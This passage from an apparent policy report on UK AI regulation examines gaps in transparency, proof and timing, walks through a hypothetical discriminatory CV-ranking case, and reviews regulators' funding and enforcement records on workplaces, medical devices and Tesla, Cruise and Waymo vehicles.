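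### When nobody can find out

People may not know that AI had a part in a decision. For public bodies, the algorithmic transparency recording standard already partly remedies this by having them publish descriptions of the algorithms they use. Hooper said that the government had made the standard mandatory but that some uses were still missing from the register. She wanted Parliament to put the standard into law.

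Companies often object that openness would expose their trade secrets. Hooper urged the committee not to be "hoodwinked" by this argument. She argued that the public needs to know that a company uses AI, what data goes into it and whether anyone tests the results, and that none of this requires publishing the code. Courts that hear commercial disputes already deal with confidential evidence in separate hearings.

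Malcolm thought the existing transparency standard was right and that companies varied in how well they met it, which would make this an enforcement problem. But a company can comply with much of data protection law by publishing a long privacy notice that hardly anyone reads. The committee's proposed duty would require organisations to say clearly that they were using AI, and why. This gap may be one of the easier ones to close, because an organisation can disclose that it uses a model without being able to explain how the model works.

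Frontier AI is harder to regulate under existing law because the important facts may be known only inside the company. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator with the power to compel access to models for testing. It thought the AI Security Institute's technical work was excellent but unconnected to regulatory action.

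### When nobody can prove it

Kevin Fong, a hospital doctor and broadcaster, told the human rights committee that heart-monitoring machines have long suggested diagnoses, and that doctors remain responsible because their training covers what the machines do and where they go wrong. With some AI systems, he said, nobody can explain how the software reached its answer. He did not know how to divide responsibility when a doctor relies on one of these systems, and thought a new framework was necessary.

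The UKJT disagreed. It accepted that AI systems were opaque and unpredictable, and that a supply chain might include a data provider, several developers and a user. But according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it concluded that these difficulties would be no greater than those courts had faced with earlier technologies. A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's fault. Courts have looser tests for some cases, for example when several wrongdoers each contribute to a harm that would have happened without any one of them. The law firm Mills & Reeve reported that the UKJT saw no reason why courts could not use these tests for AI. The UKJT's view will remain a prediction about what judges will do until enough cases reach them.

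Regulators can also get evidence that a private claimant cannot. Stephenson said the EHRC could examine the data behind a system if it found potentially discriminatory results. Malcolm expected the ICO to be able to look "under the hood" of a model by using its new power to order technical reports.

Some critics would rather change the rules of proof. The *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* recommended a reverse burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination, so that the organisation would have to show its system was fair. British equality law already partly shifts the burden in this way.

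A dedicated AI law can make companies test their systems and keep the results, so that evidence exists before anyone complains. The benefit depends on the quality of the tests, and for most high-risk uses the EU AI Act leaves those to the developer. A new law would not make an opaque model easier to understand, so an inspector enforcing the EU Act would have the same difficulty as one enforcing the Equality Act.

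### When nobody can act in time

The human rights committee thought it was a gap that regulators could not refuse approval to a new AI product, but the three witnesses who gave evidence in February were less sure. Breeze said it depended on whether AI was more like electricity, which governments largely regulate through its uses, or more like a medicine. He wanted any central AI body that Parliament created to delegate to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise. Stephenson also thought the question was open. She pointed out that healthcare was already well regulated, and said the government should first fund existing regulators properly and help them work together.

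She did give examples of slow responses. The authorities first used live facial recognition in 2016, she said, and the government was only now looking into regulating it. HMRC, the tax authority, had tried to catch people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of cases they had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come home over the Irish land border, which the data did not record. Prior approval might have caught that mistake, but so might a trial on a few hundred claims, which HMRC could have run without a new law.

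Approving a general-purpose model is harder than approving a medicine, because a medicine has a stated use and a language model has thousands of possible uses. The committee's proposal partly avoids this problem by requiring prior approval only for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Someone would still have to decide which systems qualify, and firms would have an incentive to understate their products' risks.

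The case for acting early is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's parameters for anyone to download and run. Nobody can recall such a model once thousands of people have copies, and a fine would come too late. However, most of the leading developers are in the US and China, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged. Britain could keep a model out of products sold to its own citizens, but it could not easily stop a Chinese company from publishing one.

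### A rejected job applicant

Suppose Nadia, an accountant who qualified in Pakistan, applies for a job at a British logistics company. The company ranks CVs with software from a Californian supplier. The supplier trained it on the company's past hires, nearly all of whom studied in Britain, so it gives low scores to foreign degrees. An hour after applying, Nadia gets a rejection email.

The rejected applicant has no reason to suspect that software played a part. If software made the decision without meaningful human involvement, data protection law gives her the right to information about it and to contest it. But if a manager glanced at the ranking before rejecting her, the company can argue that these safeguards don't apply. The human rights committee wants the rules tightened so that the mere presence of a human is not enough to avoid them. The problem is mainly in the law, unless the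 company ignored a duty it already had, in which case the problem is enforcement.

Nadia would claim indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. Suppose the company shortlisted 90 of 300 applicants of British origin (30%) and 6 of 100 others (6%). She would not have to explain why the software produced that result. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled on a Home Office promotion test that ethnic minority and older staff failed more often, for reasons nobody knew. It held that the claimants did not need to show the reason. If Nadia proves facts from which a tribunal could find discrimination, the burden of proof passes to the company. The company can still win by showing that the ranking was a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, such as finding people who know British tax rules.

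The applicant has only one email, and the company holds the figures she needs. A tribunal can order the company to disclose them, but only after she has brought a claim. She could once have sent her questions on a statutory form, and a tribunal could have held evasive answers against the company, but Parliament abolished that procedure in 2014. She can still ask informally, and the EHRC could demand the data, so the obstacle is partly legal and partly a matter of enforcement. Getting evidence is no harder than it would be with a human recruiter, and in one respect it is easier, because software can leave a score for every applicant, which a prejudiced manager does not.

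Nadia can sue the logistics company, which is responsible for how it recruits even though it bought the software elsewhere. The supplier is probably out of reach under equality law unless it acted as the company's agent or knowingly helped it to discriminate. Because of this gap, the supplier has little reason to fear her claim, even though it built the fault, unless its contract with the logistics company makes it pay.

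The Equality Act gave her three months to bring a claim, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six. The time runs from the rejection, even if she learns about the software a year later. A tribunal may hear a late claim if it considers that just and equitable, but she cannot count on it. The law itself creates this difficulty, and it hurts her more than it would hurt someone whose interviewer made an offensive remark, because that person would know at once.

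The tribunal charges no fee, but each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Nadia might also need a statistician. The EHRC can choose to help her, but otherwise she has to find the money or represent herself. She still has the right to sue, but the cost makes her rights harder to enforce, as it does for most people who claim discrimination.

If Nadia wins, the tribunal can award compensation without an upper limit. Because the company did not mean to discriminate, the tribunal must first consider whether other remedies would be enough. It can recommend changes that help Nadia, but not changes to help the 93 other rejected applicants of foreign origin. Tribunals could make wider recommendations about an employer's workforce until Parliament removed that power in 2015. The EHRC could investigate the company and require an action plan. If other employers had bought the same software,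 the EHRC would probably have to pursue them one at a time, because the supplier may have broken no equality law.

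## The case that the law is adequate but regulators are under-resourced

Whether the EHRC would use its powers to help someone like Nadia depends partly on money. Another view, between those of the government and the critics who want new law, is that existing law is broadly adequate for AI, but people like Nadia go without a remedy because the bodies that should enforce it lack staff, expertise and funds.

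Some regulators hold this view themselves. They know better than outsiders which cases they have had to leave alone. But public bodies have an incentive to tell Parliament they need more money, so it helps to check their evidence against what better-funded regulators have done.

At the February 2026 hearing, Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked the three regulators whether they needed more money, technical expertise, powers, guidance or clarity. Stephenson called capacity and resources one of the EHRC's biggest problems. Breeze said Ofcom's biggest challenge was the pace of change, and that Ofcom had the resources to meet it. Malcolm said the ICO could "always use more to do more" but worked within its budget. The Computer Weekly headline *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* therefore fits the EHRC much better than the other two regulators.

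### The EHRC's frozen budget

Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the EHRC's budget was set in 2012 at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to perform its statutory functions. The government has kept it there since, apart from a small cost-of-living rise that she expected for 2026–27. She put the loss in real value at 35%. The percentage depends on the measure of inflation, but by her figure the EHRC would need about £26 million a year to match its 2012 spending power.

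Its work has grown in the meantime, and it now enforces gender pay gap reporting. The Equality Act covers almost every employer, service provider and public body in Great Britain. Britain has more than a million businesses with employees, so the EHRC's budget comes to less than £17 a year for each of them. The same budget must also cover its work on schools, hospitals and human rights.

A single controversy can also take up a lot of staff time. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act, the EHRC consulted on a new code of practice and received more than 50,000 responses, compared with about 500 for the previous draft. The EHRC used AI to sort the responses into themes for staff to review, and Stephenson said that without AI the job would have taken several years or several hundred thousand pounds.

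The EHRC was asking for money well before she became chair. In a 2023 statement, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *AI safeguards ‘inadequate’, watchdog warns*, it said it needed to expand to deal with AI and could not do so without government funding. According to Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site, it also said the government had provided none of the extra resources it would need to apply the white paper's five principles on top of its existing work.

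In its early 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the Labour government promised to talk to regulators about their future capacity before setting departmental budgets. Stephenson said the EHRC never had that conversation. With more money, she said, it would look at the use of AI in social security and criminal justice, and help other regulators understand equality law. She also wanted to promote beneficial uses, such as assistive technology for disabled people. Only some of this work would lead to formal action.

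A rough example, with invented figures, shows how a tight budget discourages AI cases in particular. Suppose the EHRC investigated the logistics company that rejected Nadia. It might need two lawyers and a statistician for a year, costing £300,000, or just under 2% of its £17.1 million annual budget. It would not know at the outset whether the software was unlawful, because the company might be able to justify the ranking. If the company went to court and won, the EHRC might have to pay some of the company's legal costs. For the same money, it could pursue several sexual harassment complaints, in which witnesses can say what happened and the law is familiar. A sensible manager might well choose the harassment complaints every year without deciding that AI was unimportant.

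### Specialists, fees and grants

Breeze said that Ofcom, by contrast, had around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning, though he did not make clear whether the 60 were among the 100. But he estimated that the Online Safety Act covers about 150,000 services, or about 2,500 for each AI expert, and Ofcom also regulates telecoms, broadcasting and post.

The difference is partly due to how each regulator is funded. Ofcom gets much of its money from the industries it regulates, and the Online Safety Act lets it charge large online companies for the cost of regulating them. Organisations that handle personal data generally pay an annual fee, which funds the Information Commission's data protection work. The EHRC relies on a grant from the government, whose departments it may have to investigate. *Reform and renewal of the Equality and Human Rights Commission*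 (Ali and Pegram, 2026) discusses the EHRC's funding and independence together.

These figures cover only a few British bodies and leave out the budgets and staffing of the HSE, the CMA, the American agencies, and the EU's equality bodies and labour inspectorates. They therefore cannot show whether the EHRC is unusually poorly funded or Ofcom unusually well staffed.

Regulators could share experts, and to some extent they do. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together Ofcom, the data protection regulator, the CMA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. The EHRC probably has the most to gain of any regulator from borrowing a data scientist, but it is not a member, although it has worked with the forum on a one-off project about fairness in AI. According to Computer Weekly, at least 13 UK regulators have a remit that relates to AI. Breeze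 thought four members was about right, because a bigger group is harder to co-ordinate.

Legal powers can also substitute for funding. The data protection regulator can now make firms pay for technical reports, so it needs fewer experts of its own, though still enough to ask the right questions and notice a poor answer. The EHRC can demand data but has to pay for the analysis itself. Stephenson's distinction between powers and capacity is therefore less sharp than it sounds, and Parliament could ease her problem either by changing the law or by providing a grant.

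### Money for AI

The government announced £10 million to help regulators develop their AI capabilities in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation. Split equally among the 13 regulators that it asked for plans, the money would have given each a one-off sum of about £770,000. Three months later, the Commons science committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient.

In September 2025 the technology department announced another £2.7 million to develop regulators' capability, according to MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025). Elizabeth Greenberg reported for the technology news site Digit that the projects included analysing accident reports with AI, putting regulatory guidance on a single platform and trying out AI in nuclear waste management. The energy, aviation and nuclear regulators were among the recipients. The projects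 might make all three more efficient, and faster analysis of accident reports could help one of them spot a dangerous pattern. But the money was mainly for using AI, which does not necessarily teach regulators how to investigate the AI that other organisations use.

The DRCF received £800,000 from the AI Capability Fund, announced in the same speech, to develop a digital library that helps innovators find and follow the rules (DRCF, 2025). This money probably came out of the £2.7 million, in which case the library took about 30% of it. Clear guidance may prevent some breaches, but money spent on the library is not available for investigations.

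The choice of projects is less surprising given that the Regulatory Innovation Office ran the fund. This government unit, set up in 2024, has a remit to ensure that regulation enables innovation "rather than obstructing it", as its chair writes in the foreword to *One Year On* (2025). The office also helped to pay for the ICO's work on expanding its sandbox. In October 2025 it awarded £8.9 million to 16 projects to cut red tape and speed up technologies such as medical AI and delivery drones, according to Horton's *Government Backs Tech Innovation Drive To Transform Public Services* (2025). That is close to the roughly £9 million a year that the EHRC has lost to inflation by Stephenson's figure, though the innovation money did not permanently increase anyone's budget.

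Narayan accepted before the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government still had to build the public sector's capability to apply existing law to AI, and gave the AI Security Institute as his main example. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the technology department at the time. It cannot enforce any law, but Breeze said its work was very helpful to Ofcom. It could help other regulators too, if they had staff to act on its findings.

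The EU, by contrast, adopted two directives in 2024 that require member states to give equality bodies the staff, technology and money they need to work effectively. The recitals, which explain a directive but are not binding, add that equality bodies should be able to assess whether automated systems comply with discrimination law. Member states had until June 2026 to put the directives into national law. The directives set no minimum budget, so a government and its equality body can still disagree about what "effectively" requires, but the equality body can at least cite a legal standard. The EHRC has no similar standard to cite because the UK has left the EU.

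### Would more money produce cases?

The EHRC ran something close to an experiment when it set up a fund in November 2021 to support people bringing race discrimination claims. It closed the fund to new applicants in January 2024. The fund received 82 applications and paid for 47 cases, according to the EHRC's *Annual report and accounts 2024–25*. One was brought by Kerry-Ann Knight, a former British Army corporal who alleged years of racist and sexist abuse. She received an apology and a substantial settlement from the Ministry of Defence, and said she could not have taken on the Army without the EHRC's money.

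The fund is good evidence that money set aside for legal help leads to lawsuits, at least where people already know they have a grievance. It is weaker evidence for AI cases. Knight knew what her colleagues had said to her, but someone in Nadia's position would not know to apply, so the EHRC would have to find such cases first.

Gender pay gap reporting shows how much a small regulator can achieve when breaches are easy to see. Larger employers must publish their pay figures by a fixed date, so the EHRC can compare a list of employers with a list of reports. The same annual report records that, on a frozen budget, only six organisations missed the April 2024 deadline, and all of them had complied by October. The EHRC has no equivalent list of employers that use AI to rank job applicants. If Parliament required employers to register or disclose those systems, the EHRC could check compliance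 cheaply. This supports creating a new duty as well as increasing the EHRC's grant.

Ofcom's experience also counts against a purely financial explanation, because more staff would not have let it act on the chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act.

The FCA is better funded still. Levies on financial firms pay for it, and its budget is many times the EHRC's. Yet in January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the government were "not doing enough" to manage the risks of AI to consumers and the financial system, according to the law firm BLG's briefing *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This criticism doesn't show how many cases the FCA has brought, and the FCA may have had good reasons for holding back. But an organisation of that size can choose its priorities, and a shortage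 of resources like the EHRC's can hardly explain a cautious approach to AI.

Priorities can change while a regulator's statutory powers stay the same. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the CMA had been one of the leading regulators investigating foundation models. Then the government replaced its chair with a former Amazon executive, and the CMA later dropped its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, so the merger rules did not apply. That may fully explain the decision. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new leadership made a difference, but neither explanation involves the size of the CMA's budget.

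Birtwistle saw a broader pattern, in which the government had asked regulators how they would support economic growth, legally required some of them to consider it, and wanted to cut the cost of regulation to business by 25%. Malcolm told the later hearing that the ICO could encourage firms to adopt AI and still use its powers when the public needed protection. That is possible, but both jobs draw on the same staff. If the government gave a regulator ten more AI specialists and kept up the pressure for growth, some would probably end up running sandboxes.

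In the United States, Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 97 lawsuits that the EEOC filed on the substance of discrimination claims in the fiscal year ending in September 2026. The number was similar the year before, and the general trend is towards fewer lawsuits. The count covers every kind of job discrimination, and few of these cases are likely to involve AI. Title VII's prohibitions have not changed since the EEOC was suing more often, so a gap in the statute is a poor explanation for the decline. Fewer staff or different priorities could explain it, and a later section looks at the change of government behind both.

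The most useful test of this argument would be a small regulator that had brought several AI-harm cases on little money. The EHRC is not an obvious example. To show the committee what it did about AI, Stephenson described its support for an Uber Eats driver's private claim. The later sections on individual regulators are better places to look for an example.

The evidence so far suggests that money would help most where a regulator already has the powers and wants to use them, as the EHRC does. It can examine the data behind a discriminatory system, it has asked for funds to do so since at least 2023, and its legal support fund has paid for cases. More money would do much less for Ofcom, whose main difficulty was the scope of its law, or for a regulator that ministers had told to put growth first. Birtwistle said regulators were "not well resourced or empowered" to address AI, and he may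 have been right on both counts.

### Where the three positions part

People who know the regulators well support each of the three positions, so the hearings cannot settle which is right. But the positions lead to different expectations about what happened next, and four questions distinguish them.

| Question | If existing law is enough | If the law has gaps | If regulators lack resources |
|---|---|---|---|
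| Did regulators act? | They took formal action over AI harm in many sectors, and found some of the problems themselves | They acted against deployers but seldom reached developers, however much money they had | Those with more staff and specialists took more action under similar laws |
| Does enforcement last? | It continues under new governments, because the laws remain in force | It fades easily, because general laws leave regulators free to ignore AI | It falls when governments cut staff and recovers when they restore them |
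| Do governments close gaps? | They pass narrow fixes soon after somebody reports a problem | They act late, or only after serious harm | They may amend the law, but then fail to fund the people who must enforce it |
| Do dedicated AI laws do better? | They mostly repeat existing duties and add few cases | They lead to cases and safeguards that older laws did not | They do no better unless governments also pay for enforcement |

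The entries are simplified, and many people hold more than one of these views. Stephenson wanted existing regulators funded first but accepted that there might be gaps. The government has conceded that the most advanced models may need new duties.

All three positions would be consistent with regulators bringing few cases, so the reasons for the low number are more informative than the number itself. If a regulator closed an investigation because the law did not cover the developer, the critics who see gaps are right about that case. Stephenson is right if the regulator never opened an investigation because its only statistician was busy. Regulators do not always publish their reasons, and sometimes both explanations apply.

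Doubts about whether enforcement will last are especially awkward for defenders of existing law, because their argument assumes that regulators will keep applying it. A new government can cut a regulator's budget, replace its leaders and change its priorities within months. If the number of cases then falls, any of these changes could be the cause. A fair test would need a regulator whose staffing changed while its leadership and priorities did not, or the reverse, and such situations are rare.

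## What safety regulators did about workplaces, medical devices and vehicles

Safety regulators' records on AI differ widely, although the claim that existing law already covers AI ought to be strongest on safety. In the US, makers of driving software have repeatedly recalled it under a 1966 law, while Britain's HSE has mostly published research and advice about AI at work.

### The general duty on employers

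Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty covers systems of work as well as equipment, so it can apply to algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign tasks, set targets or rate staff.

Suppose a warehouse uses AI to set workers' hourly picking targets, and the AI raises the targets whenever most of the shift reaches them. After a few months, several workers have strained backs. The employer should have assessed that risk before turning the software on, and capped the targets or added breaks once the injuries began. The employer has the same duty if a robot arm that learns its own movements swings into a walkway.

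Section 40 of the Act also helps HSE prove its case. Once HSE has shown that the work exposed employees to a risk, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. HSE would need to show that people working at the pace the AI set were likely to get hurt, and sickness records and evidence from a specialist in strain injuries might be enough. It would not need to explain why the AI chose a particular target.

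American law requires the regulator to prove more. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 also has a general duty clause, but to enforce it the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard, that the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. This is hard to prove for strained backs and wrists, but OSHA has to rely on the general clause for them because Congress repealed its detailed rule in 2001.

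### What HSE has done about AI

HSE published a statement of its approach to AI in spring 2024. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, HSE treated three of the white paper's five principles as key to its work: safety, transparency and accountability. It did not include fairness or contestability, although a worker given an impossible target might care most about being able to challenge it.

That September, in *Help shape the future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and health and safety* (2024), HSE asked companies for examples of AI they were using or trying out. The resulting report drew on about 250 cases, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*. The cases fell into four areas, including the control of vehicles and machinery and the monitoring of workers. HSE therefore knew that employers were already using AI in ways that could injure people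 or put them under pressure.

At HSE's annual meeting in July 2025, Rob McGill of the union Unite said he had seen excessive use of AI to monitor workers and asked what HSE was doing about it. HSE's chief executive, Sarah Albon, answered that such monitoring was not "Big Brother" unless employers used it for purposes beyond safety, and gave the example of a camera that spots someone without protective equipment (British Safety Council, *HSE defends use of AI for protecting workers at AGM*). That is a fair defence of the camera, but it doesn't help a worker whose employer uses the same footage to measure how long each task takes.

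HSE's current account of its AI work lists sandboxes, technical standards and research, including a study of whether people in hazardous industries think less carefully when they rely on AI, but no enforcement notices or prosecutions. Its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI. HSE has said since 2024 that the law applies whatever the technology, so employers have waited more than two years for a detailed explanation of what that means for them.

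HSE regularly takes enforcement action. In 2025 it issued more than 4,800 notices and completed 265 prosecutions, which led to fines of over £34 million, or about £130,000 per case, according to Bridges, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*. Bridges also described the first prohibition notice HSE had ever issued to an occupational health provider, a company that checks workers' health for employers. HSE had found untrained and unsupervised staff doing the checks. Inspectors can evidently apply the 1974 Act to a new kind of business, but only once they have found a serious risk there.

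### Warehouses and couriers

OSHA's best-known cases on the pace of work concern Amazon. In 2023 the agency cited several of the company's warehouses for exposing workers to back and joint injuries through frequent lifting, heavy packages, awkward postures and long hours. In December 2024 Amazon settled the cases, paying $145,000 and agreeing to ergonomic measures at its warehouses nationwide, and OSHA withdrew most of the citations.

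Amazon uses software to track how fast its warehouse staff work, but OSHA cited the company over lifting and could make its case without examining the software. This supports the premise that harms matter more than tools, but it also shows a weakness in that approach, because a warehouse can buy better workbenches and still let software set an exhausting pace. Washington state, which runs its own workplace safety programme, went further in 2021. Its inspectors cited an Amazon warehouse in DuPont and linked injuries there directly to the company's systems for monitoring and disciplining staff. Amazon contested the citation.

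The nearest European equivalent comes from Italy. In February 2021, after an investigation that began with road accidents involving couriers, prosecutors in Milan told four food delivery companies to give about 60,000 riders proper contracts and demanded €733 million for breaches of workplace safety law. The companies' apps assigned work to the riders and rated them. But the alleged breaches were failures to provide the training, equipment and health checks that employees get, so the case depended on the riders' employment status, not on how the apps worked.

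No single register collects the decisions of the EU's national labour inspectorates, so similar cases may exist that are little known outside their own country. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, should make such cases easier to bring. It requires platforms to assess the risks that their automated systems pose to workers' safety and forbids them to use those systems to put undue pressure on workers. It does not cover ordinary warehouses. Some data protection authorities have also fined employers for monitoring workers, as a later section describes.

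### Accident reports that leave out the software

British employers must report deaths, serious injuries and some work-related diseases to HSE. On the form, they choose a type of accident, such as contact with moving machinery or being hit by a moving vehicle. None of the types refers to software, so an employer can fill in the form correctly without mentioning AI.

Work-related stress is the harm most likely to come from algorithmic targets, but it may not reach HSE at all because employers do not have to report it. Surveys and sickness figures show it only in the aggregate. Bridges put the number of people suffering from work-related stress, depression or anxiety at one million in 2025, the second annual rise in a row. That figure does not show how many of them had targets set by software.

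The absence of AI from HSE's enforcement record is therefore weak evidence that AI is harmless at work, and also weak evidence that HSE has ignored it. If AI software had played a part in one in a hundred of the 2025 notices, about 48 AI cases would be on file under other names. HSE planned to consult in 2026/27 on changes to the reporting rules, including what people want from a digital reporting service. A question about whether software controlled the machine or set the pace of work would be easy to add.

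### How regulators clear medical devices

Medical devices need clearance before sale, so regulators can learn that a product contains AI before it injures anyone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some health software as a medical device, depending mainly on what the maker intends it to do. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that only some of the AI used in health care falls into this category. For example, a hospital can normally use AI to schedule appointments or process bills without the FDA's involvement.

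A device can reach the US market in three main ways. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If there is no comparable product and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for a De Novo classification. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. In July 2025 the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's public list, 96% of which had come through the 510(k) route.

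Under the 510(k) route, the maker of a program that marks possible bleeding on brain scans might run it on several hundred stored scans and show that it misses no more bleeds than an older program. The maker would not normally have to show that patients recover better, or that a tired radiologist working at night uses the program well. The older program may have reached the market through a similar comparison. Critics of the evidence mainly object to these limits, which apply to 510(k) devices in general. They matter more for AI because a program's accuracy can fall when a hospital's scanners or patients differ from those in the test.

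The FDA authorised ten AI devices in the first decade after 1995 and 253 in 2024. By September 2026 the FDA's list had 1,614 devices, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The true total is higher, because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* is not comprehensive and leaves out authorised devices until the agency has published a summary of its decision. For most applications, the public sees only these summaries, which omit much of what makers submit.

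None of the AI-based medical devices the FDA had authorised by September 2026 used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA was still asking how it should assess generative AI devices. Its discussion paper suggested testing a model's competence on benchmarks, then confirming the results in clinical use, and monitoring riskier products more closely after sale (AuntMinnie, *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*). Comments closed on 19 October. Anyone can ask a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain, and its developer needs no clearance unless it offers the chatbot as a medical device, so prior approval can miss the product that most people use.

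Britain's checks on AI medical devices are lighter than the word "approval" suggests. Independent organisations called approved bodies, not the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), check the riskier devices before sale. Makers of the lowest-risk devices, Class I, declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. The MHRA has proposed moving some AI products out of Class I, but Bird & Bird found that Britain had not yet made any binding change to the 2002 device regulations to deal with AI. The MHRA had instead issued guidance, run a sandbox called the AI Airlock and launched a call for evidence, which closed in February 2026, for a national commission on AI in health care. The EU has gone further by including extra duties for medical devices in its AI Act, but those duties have not started.

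### What happens after clearance

American device makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their products, and the FDA can order a recall if a maker refuses to act. These duties predate AI. Researchers writing in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 found 182 recalls involving 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason, and the researchers linked recalls to a lack of clinical validation.

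These recalls are formal actions, and they reach the company that built the product. But a recalled device that contains AI may have a fault unrelated to the AI, such as a bad cable in a scanner, so 182 is too high as a count of cases where AI caused harm. The count also leaves out a program that misses one tumour in fifty, because each missed tumour looks like a doctor's mistake or bad luck. Clearance identifies the product, which makes a recall possible, but someone still has to notice the error.

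An AI device can also change after clearance, when its maker retrains the software. The FDA lets makers agree with it in advance on the changes they may make without a new application. The agency's final guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime was on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit.

### Tesla's recalls and investigations

In the US, car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards rather than approving new models in advance. Under a 1966 statute, a manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must fix it free of charge and report it to NHTSA within five working days. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report serious crashes in which a driver-assistance or self-driving system was on shortly before impact.

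NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a driver supervises, after cars using it hit parked emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it decides on a recall. That stage normally takes less than a year (Krisher, *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious*, 2022), but this one took about 18 months. In December 2023 Tesla recalled roughly two million cars and updated their software to give inattentive drivers more warnings. Four months later NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had continued to crash.

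Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also needs a driver to supervise it. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with an early version because they could break traffic rules at junctions. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility, such as sun glare and fog. The agency later upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles and suspected that Tesla was under-reporting crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA's summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency had learned of seven through compulsory reports or the press.

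On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, into FSD cars that ran red lights or broke other traffic laws. It covered about 2.9 million vehicles and drew on drivers' complaints, compulsory crash reports and press reports, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The insurance publication Carrier Management (2025) counted 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In December NHTSA sent Tesla questions to answer by 19 January. Tesla asked for more time on some of them because of the volume of data, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those to 13 April 2026, six months after the investigation began.

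The recalls count as formal actions. The investigations do not, regardless of how many cars they cover, and neither does NHTSA's inquiry into the Cybercab, Tesla's taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla self-certified the car and started carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, partly to find out whether Tesla had decided that some federal standards did not apply to the car (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Within twelve days the agency had ordered Tesla to prove under oath that the car met the standards, with $139 million at stake, according to Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026). Under a system of prior approval, Tesla would have had to prove this before carrying any passengers.

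### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis have no driver, which makes it much easier to say who is responsible for a mistake. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car knocked a woman into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

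Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, made five recalls in the year to November 2026. The first concerned school buses. Drivers in the US must stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had updated all 3,067 recalled vehicles by 17 November 2025. NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 and said that most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the fix (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

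In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that might slow but not stop before a flooded lane on a fast road. In June it recalled 3,871 that could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Six such incidents had occurred in Phoenix and seven near San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways nine days later.

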